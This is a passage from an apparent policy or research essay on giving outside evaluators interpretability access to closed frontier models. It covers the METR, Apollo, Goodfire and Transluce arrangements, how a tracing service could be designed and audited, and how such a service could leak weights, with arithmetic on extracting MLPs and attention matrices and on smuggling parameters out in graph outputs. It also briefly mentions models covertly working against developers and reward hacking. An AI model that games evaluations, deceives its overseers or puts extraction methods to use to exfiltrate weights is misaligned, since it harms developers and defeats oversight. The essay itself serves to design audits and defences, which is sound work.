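**Anthropic.** In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving this access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited access.

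It is unclear whether METR could trace a model under these terms. NDTV says model architecture remains off limits to METR, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says Anthropic may redact certain architecture details from METR's reports. METR could hardly trace a model without knowing how its layers are arranged, but if Anthropic only redacts such details from reports, METR could compute a graph and publish it without the layer numbers.

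Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's view that evaluators should ideally have the access of "an employee studying similar questions". For circuit tracing, that employee would be on the interpretability team, whose tools a risk assessment team may not have.

**OpenAI.** On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a general list of what they may receive, which includes model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes more specific terms for three of them, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the fourth arrangement:

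| Organisation | What it will examine | Access described |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, with tools and compute for its own tests |
| Goodfire | Training runs, for monitoring, debugging and alignment | Model internals, which it will analyse with its own software |
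| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks on site to review those evaluations |

Of these terms, only Goodfire's explicitly mention internals. The general list's mention of checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, doesn't necessarily mean full access. METR's terms, for example, are for sampling checkpoints, which means generating text from them. Apollo's terms might allow more, although Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property.

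Goodfire's assignment seems to be the first publicly documented case of an outside organisation analysing the internals of a closed frontier model. It may well not involve circuit tracing. The terms Mowshowitz quotes don't specify a method, and Goodfire used probes in its recent work on reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a particular signal in a model's activations. It needs only read access and takes much less compute to train than a transcoder.

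Probes are also better suited to monitoring a training run. Training keeps changing the model's weights, so transcoders made for one checkpoint might not fit the next. Goodfire could still trace a few prompts at a checkpoint where probe results looked suspicious, if it had suitable transcoders.

The independence of this work is also doubtful. OpenAI says its own researchers are the primary audience, although Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which Anthropic already backs.

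Critics have mostly complained about other limits. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. Access to employees matters for interpretability too, because an outsider given a set of transcoders would need to ask the people who trained them about known faults, such as kinds of text the transcoders reconstruct badly.

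### Checking the published graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku

For now, the public depends on developers for attribution graphs of closed models. The best-known collection is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku names state capitals, adds numbers, plans rhymes and refuses requests, among other things.

Readers can check parts of this work. Anthropic published interactive graphs with example passages for the features, so anyone can judge whether a label such as "say a capital" fits the text that activates the feature. They can also follow the edges to see whether the written explanation leaves out an important path. While a provider still offers the model, readers can test its behaviour on new prompts. If the graph for the Dallas question is right, Haiku should also be able to name the capital when the prompt mentions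 other Texan cities. But a model that had memorised each answer would pass this test too.

In the addition example, a customer could confirm that Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95, if the interface passes the prompt to the model unchanged. But they couldn't repeat the edits to the features for the last digits, which are the main evidence for the proposed mechanism. One of those edits gave an answer that didn't fit the simplest prediction, and an outsider would want to investigate why.

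An outsider also can't try a different set of transcoders or check whether the part of Haiku's computation hidden in the error nodes contains another mechanism.

Experiments on open models provide some indirect support. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both seem to go from Dallas to Texas to Austin, so it would be surprising if Haiku did nothing similar. But a similar mechanism in another model can't confirm the details of Haiku's graph, and the support is weakest for behaviour peculiar to one model, such as the effects of its safety training.

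The published cases are also a selection. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Outsiders can't examine the other three quarters or test whether the proportion holds on new prompts. Charnock and colleagues make a similar point about evaluations in general, arguing that stable outside access makes it harder for a developer to report only its best runs.

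*Frontier AI Auditing* classifies audits by how much the auditor must rely on the company's word. It recommends access to non-public information, which can include model internals. It says auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest of its four levels, and that the top two levels are infeasible for now. Repeating a published graph would be a much more modest test. If METR's access at Anthropic turns out to include the interpretability tools, its staff could choose a few of the Haiku prompts, add some of their own, and report how often the results of the edits match the graphs.

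## A tracing service run by the owner of a closed model

Goodfire and METR negotiated their access one company at a time. For outsiders to trace a closed model more routinely, its owner would need to run a service. The service could return raw activations and gradients, run outsiders' code on the owner's servers, or compute the graphs itself. Researchers who do more of the work themselves have to take less on trust, but they could also learn more about the weights.

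### Returning raw activations and gradients

Such a service would resemble NDIF with the parameters hidden. The caller could send text, read activations at any layer, set values during a run, and start backward passes from any vector, with stop-gradients where needed.

All four stages would work. The researcher would train the transcoders, compute the graphs, label them, and request edits to check them. For a large model, transferring the transcoders' training data could take months.

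The researcher would pay for the training, which is by far the largest cost, and presumably a metered fee for the rest. They would have to trust that the numbers came from the right model, but little else. They could check the numbers against one another. For example, the residual stream before an MLP plus that MLP's output must equal the stream after it.

A tracing service would reveal so much about the model that few owners would offer it to anyone they wouldn't also trust with most of the weights.

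### Running the researcher's code

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, proposed a way for outside researchers to study a private model without receiving its internals. A researcher uploads a tool that automates an interpretability analysis, and the developer runs it on the model and sends back the results. He wanted to separate software as a tool, which people can use remotely, from software as information, which they can copy. He left open whether researchers could study specific neurons this way or only the model's higher-level functioning.

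For circuit tracing, the researcher would upload code to train transcoders, compute attribution graphs and make edits. This is the most practical design for training because the activations never leave the owner's systems. The transcoders would stay there too, unless the owner agreed to release them.

Someone would have to pay for time on the owner's GPUs. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT for a 9-billion-parameter model takes 3,844 GPU-hours to train, which would cost about $11,500 if an H100 rented for $3 an hour. A CLT for a frontier model would cost far more, and researchers usually need several attempts to find good settings. They could save some of that money by fixing ordinary bugs on an open model first.

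Graphs, labels and edits would all work, but slowly if staff had to approve every result. A researcher usually decides what to edit after looking at the graph, so even a simple study would need two rounds of approval. The owner could speed this up by approving a format in advance, such as a pruned graph with rounded edge weights, and automatically releasing any result that fits it.

The owner also has to guard against code that steals the weights. For instance, a program could hide parameters in the last digits of the edge values it returns. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers an attacker who has broken into a model server and has to get the weights out over the network. The attacker has to move a lot of data, and the paper assumes that part of a model is worth far less than all of it, so a cap on outgoing data would help.

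How well a tracing service protects the model's weights depends on what the researcher may take out. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes. An unpruned graph can be nearly 300 megabytes, so about 55 of them could carry the whole model. A pruned graph with 55 nodes has at most 3,025 edges, or about 12 kilobytes at four bytes each, so carrying the model would take over a million pruned graphs. Compressing the weights would lower both numbers, but even a tenfold reduction would leave more than 100,000 pruned graphs. However, a cap on how much data the researcher takes out can't protect small secrets, such as the number of layers.

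The researcher would have to trust the owner to run the code unaltered on the right model and to release unflattering results. A contract could limit the owner's reasons for withholding results and let the researcher publish how many were withheld, much as METR is allowed to publicly question Anthropic's redactions.

The owner can also read the researcher's code and prompts, so it could prepare for a test of deceptive behaviour.

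### Returning finished graphs

In the most restrictive design, the owner trains the transcoders and runs something like Neuronpedia for its own model. The researcher sends a prompt, chooses which output to explain, and gets back a pruned graph with example passages for each feature. The researcher can then request edits by specifying the feature, the position, the new activation and the range of layers.

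The owner would pay to train the transcoders once per model version, and it might have trained them anyway for its own research, as Anthropic did for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A full-sized graph takes about as much computation as running the model over the text of four novels. The owner could charge for that computation as it does for ordinary use.

This would be enough for most of the case studies described so far. The Texas and California swap, for example, needs two graphs and a few edits. But researchers couldn't try a different kind of transcoder or look inside an error node. They also couldn't explain an attention pattern unless the owner built query-key tracing into the service.

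An owner might want to hide some features, such as those related to weapons. Deleting them from the graph could make the remaining paths seriously misleading. It would be better to keep them as unlabelled nodes with their edges intact, so that the researcher can see that something is missing and how much it matters.

The researcher has to trust the model's owner for nearly everything, including the quality of the transcoders, the correctness of the code, the choice of passages, and the reported effects of edits. They could rely less on that trust by asking for evidence with every graph.

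### Checks an outsider could demand

The service could return each feature's preactivation, its incoming edges, and one number for the bias and everything that pruning removed. The edges and that number should sum to the preactivation. The sum would be wrong if the code left out the stop-gradients at the MLPs or failed to freeze the normalization, so checking it would catch some serious mistakes. It wouldn't catch fraud, because the owner supplies both the preactivation and the numbers that should add up to it. The check would also pass even if the transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs very poorly and the error nodes made up the difference.

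For every graph, the owner should publish the reconstruction error at each layer and position, and the share of influence on the output that passes through error nodes. Averages across graphs hide the worst cases, such as the disguised malware request.

The researcher should choose the edits, and the owner should deliver the graph before learning what they are. The edits can then include features that should have no effect, and random features for comparison. The researcher should also fix the range of layers in advance instead of picking the one with the largest effect. An honest service will sometimes return results that contradict its own graphs, as happened with Haiku's addition, so a record with no failures would be suspicious.

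The owner could let outsiders check its tracing code by running the same code on an open model, Gemma 2 2B, with public transcoders. Outsiders would send their own prompts through the interface used for the closed model, compute graphs for those prompts with circuit-tracer, and compare the results. With identical settings, the two sets of graphs should agree except for rounding. This would test the owner's code quite well, but it would not test the transcoders for the closed model.

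None of these checks would expose an owner that invented its results carefully enough. To catch that, someone independent has to recompute a sample of graphs from the actual activations. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests sharing the most sensitive information with only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Two or three people with that access could recompute twenty graphs chosen at random from those that outsiders had requested, and nobody else would need access to the raw activations.

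### What each design reveals about the weights

Raw access reveals the most because the data for training a transcoder can also train a copy of the MLP. In a model the shape of Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP has three matrices of 4,096 by 14,336 numbers, or 176 million parameters. The 32 MLPs hold about 70 percent of the model's parameters. Someone with the MLPs' inputs and outputs could fit an MLP of the same shape to each layer separately, which is much easier than imitating the whole model from the text it generates.

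Each token supplies 4,096 output numbers per MLP, so about 43,000 tokens supply as many numbers as an MLP has weights. One set of transcoders for this model used 10 billion tokens, over 200,000 times as many. The equations relating the weights to the outputs are nonlinear, so having enough of them doesn't guarantee that anyone could recover the exact weights, but with that much data a close working copy seems likely.

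Gradients reveal the attention heads' OV matrices in a more direct way. Suppose a backward pass starts from a vector $e$ at position $t$, just after an attention layer. With the attention patterns and normalization denominators frozen, the vector that arrives at an earlier position $s$ is

$$g_s = \frac{1}{n_s} \sum_h \alpha^h_{ts}\, W_{OV,h}^{\top}\, e$$

The caller chose $e$ and can read $\alpha$ and $n$ through the same interface. Only the OV matrices are unknown, so each number in $g_s$ gives a linear equation in their entries. Freezing makes these equations linear for the same reason it makes exact edges possible.

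In a layer of width 4,096 with 32 heads, each OV matrix has 16.8 million entries, but a head usually works through far fewer dimensions, such as 128. With 128 dimensions, each matrix has only about 1.03 million independent numbers, so the layer has about 33 million unknowns. One backward pass on a 75-token prompt returns up to 307,000 numbers at that layer. Many of them are redundant, so an attacker would need far more than the roughly 110 passes obtained by dividing 33 million by 307,000. But a single full-sized graph can take thousands of passes, so a researcher might collect enough equations without intending to.

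The owner could make this harder by withholding the attention patterns, which the server can freeze without revealing. The equations would then contain products of unknowns.

Finished graphs reveal much less. Each edge is a single number that depends on a decoder vector, an encoder vector and every path between them, and the researcher knows none of these. The owner gives away mostly high-level information, such as the number of layers and which concepts the model represents. But the owner should limit what it returns after an edit, because returning the full set of logits each time would expose the model's last layer.

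If the owner released the transcoders, it would be publishing an approximation of all the model's MLPs. Some of it could be quite close, since many transcoder features in later layers nearly match single neurons. The transcoders contain no attention heads, so they wouldn't be a working model, but they would save a competitor some of the work of building one. The owner also couldn't take them back. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 attacks that exploit explanations of machine learning models, points out that limits on queries do nothing once an explanation model is public.

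Example passages can also leak the model's training data if the owner draws them from it. Drawing them from public text would avoid this, but public text might contain few examples of features that the model learned from private data.

### The published evidence on stealing weights

The best-known attack on commercial models needed only an ordinary interface. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the unembedding matrices of two OpenAI models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12. They estimated that recovering the matrix of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would cost about $2,000. The attack works because a model computes one logit for each token in its vocabulary, often about 100,000, by applying the unembedding matrix to a vector with only a few thousand dimensions. With enough lists of logits, an attacker can work out the number of dimensions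 and then the matrix, up to an unknown linear transformation.

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers, because the rest of the model is nonlinear. A service offering raw access would remove much of that obstacle, because it would supply each layer's inputs and outputs separately and freeze the nonlinear parts of attention.

Gradients make a model even easier to steal. The gradient of a linear model is simply its weights, so one query reveals them all. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that for a simple network with $h$ neurons and $d$ inputs, an attacker needs roughly $h \log h$ gradient queries, or about $d$ times as many ordinary queries. They also copied a small image classifier to 95 percent accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary ones. The advantage fell to about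 tenfold for two larger image networks, so it may well be even smaller for a language model.

*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies a single attention head whose inputs the attacker can choose freely. For a model of width $d$, about $d^2$ queries are enough to recover the head's combined query-key matrix exactly. If the head uses only $r$ dimensions, the number of queries grows with $rd$ instead. With several heads, the output alone doesn't determine the parameters, but any parameters that produce the same output would serve an attacker equally well. The bigger obstacle is that nobody has yet given a general method for several heads, although an interface that returned each head's attention pattern separately would make the problem easier.

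According to *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025), recovering all the parameters of a model with billions of them remains impractical. The attacks described above are consistent with this, since they recovered either one layer of a language model or all of a very small network. But none of them used anything close to raw access to every layer, so they probably understate the risk of a service that provides it. For a service that returns finished graphs, the only clear risk they show is from returning logits.

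### What the usual protections can and can't do

Rate limits work well for a service that returns finished graphs, since a researcher can do a lot with a few hundred of them. With raw access, legitimate tracing needs so many passes through the model that rate limits work badly. Carlini and colleagues note that attackers can get around limits by opening many accounts. This would be less of a problem if the owner opened the service only to researchers whose identity it had checked.

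Rounding or adding noise makes stolen weights less accurate but may not prevent the theft. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that their attack still works when the answers are slightly wrong, although it tolerates less error as the model gets wider. Milli and colleagues found that averaging gradients over nearby inputs gave almost no protection. Larger errors would stop more attacks but would also make the edges too inaccurate to use. Rounding is much more useful for finished graphs, where two or three digits per edge are enough for a reader and leave little room for hidden data.

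A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that hides its contents even from whoever runs the machine. It can also produce a signed statement of what software it loaded. A researcher could use one to run code on the model without the owner reading the code, and be assured that the owner hadn't altered it. But an enclave doesn't make the results safer to release, because the approved output could still contain enough equations to solve for the weights. Hiding the code also makes it harder for the owner to spot a program designed to steal weights, so the limits on output would have to be stricter.

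Enclaves may not be ready for a tracing service. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before companies can rely on them at scale, and that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

The remaining option is to choose carefully who gets access. Shevlane suggests giving deeper access to trusted researchers who agree not to share anything that would help others reproduce the model. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything a visitor does, and rooms where people can read documents but not remove them. These make deliberate theft much riskier. But people still remember what they learn, and Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers might carry knowledge from one to another. Vetting also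 limits who can check the company's claims, and the company usually chooses them.

### Why a production server can't trace

The servers that answer customers are built for speed, which causes several problems for tracing:

- They usually compute attention in small blocks and never store the whole pattern. For a 100,000-token conversation, the pattern of a single head would take up 20 gigabytes at two bytes per number.
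- They only run the model forwards. They discard most intermediate values as soon as the next layer has used them, and have no software for backward passes.
- They often use quantized weights, which means weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits each to save memory. Research software may not be able to run backward passes on these formats.
- Many large models use mixture-of-experts layers, in which a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many separate MLPs.

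The owner can solve most of these problems by loading the same weights onto separate machines with ordinary research software. For short prompts, this software can store every attention pattern and run as many backward passes as needed without slowing down other users. To reproduce the effects of quantization, the owner would convert the rounded weights back to a more convenient format instead of using the original weights. The owner would need enough GPUs to hold the model, and they would sit idle when nobody was tracing. A developer with its own interpretability team probably has such machines already. Anthropic, for example, built Garçon for this purpose.

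Mixture-of-experts layers are a problem for the transcoders rather than the server. A transcoder can treat the whole layer as one MLP, and the backward passes stop at the layer's output, so they don't go through the router. Circuit-tracer already offers a CLT for GPT-OSS 20B, which has such layers. But the transcoder has to imitate many MLPs at once, so it may need more features. An edit could also change which experts the router picks, causing a sudden jump that the graph doesn't predict.

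### Showing that the copy is the deployed model

A separate copy solves the technical problems, but it might not be the model that customers use. An owner could trace an older or safer version, perhaps by mistake.

The easiest way to test whthe tracing service runs the same model as the public product is to send both the same prompts, using an ordinary customer account for the product. Any hidden system prompts would also have to match. If the models are the same, the most likely next tokens should nearly always match, and so should the log-probabilities if the product returns them. Small differences are normal because the two sets of machines add numbers in a different order. The test would reveal a smaller or much older model, but it could easily miss a version with a little extra training that changed its behaviour on only a few kinds of prompt, so it should include the prompts that the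 researcher wants to trace.

A stronger test uses a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if any part of the file changes. The owner would publish the hash of the deployed weights, and an auditor on site would check that both the production servers and the research copy had loaded files with that hash. If the two used different formats, their hashes would differ, and the auditor would have to repeat the conversion. Without an auditor, the hash only stops the owner from later claiming that it had deployed different weights.

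Cryptography could in principle replace the auditor. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a result came from weights with a given hash without revealing the weights. Charnock and colleagues consider these proofs too inefficient at present, and a graph that takes thousands of backward passes to compute would be especially demanding. Signed statements from secure enclaves would take less computation, but the production servers would need to run in enclaves too.

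The owner would have to repeat whichever test it uses each time the model changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and expire automatically when those conditions change. A tracing service could do this simply by printing the hash on every graph, so that readers can tell whether the graph still describes the model they are using.
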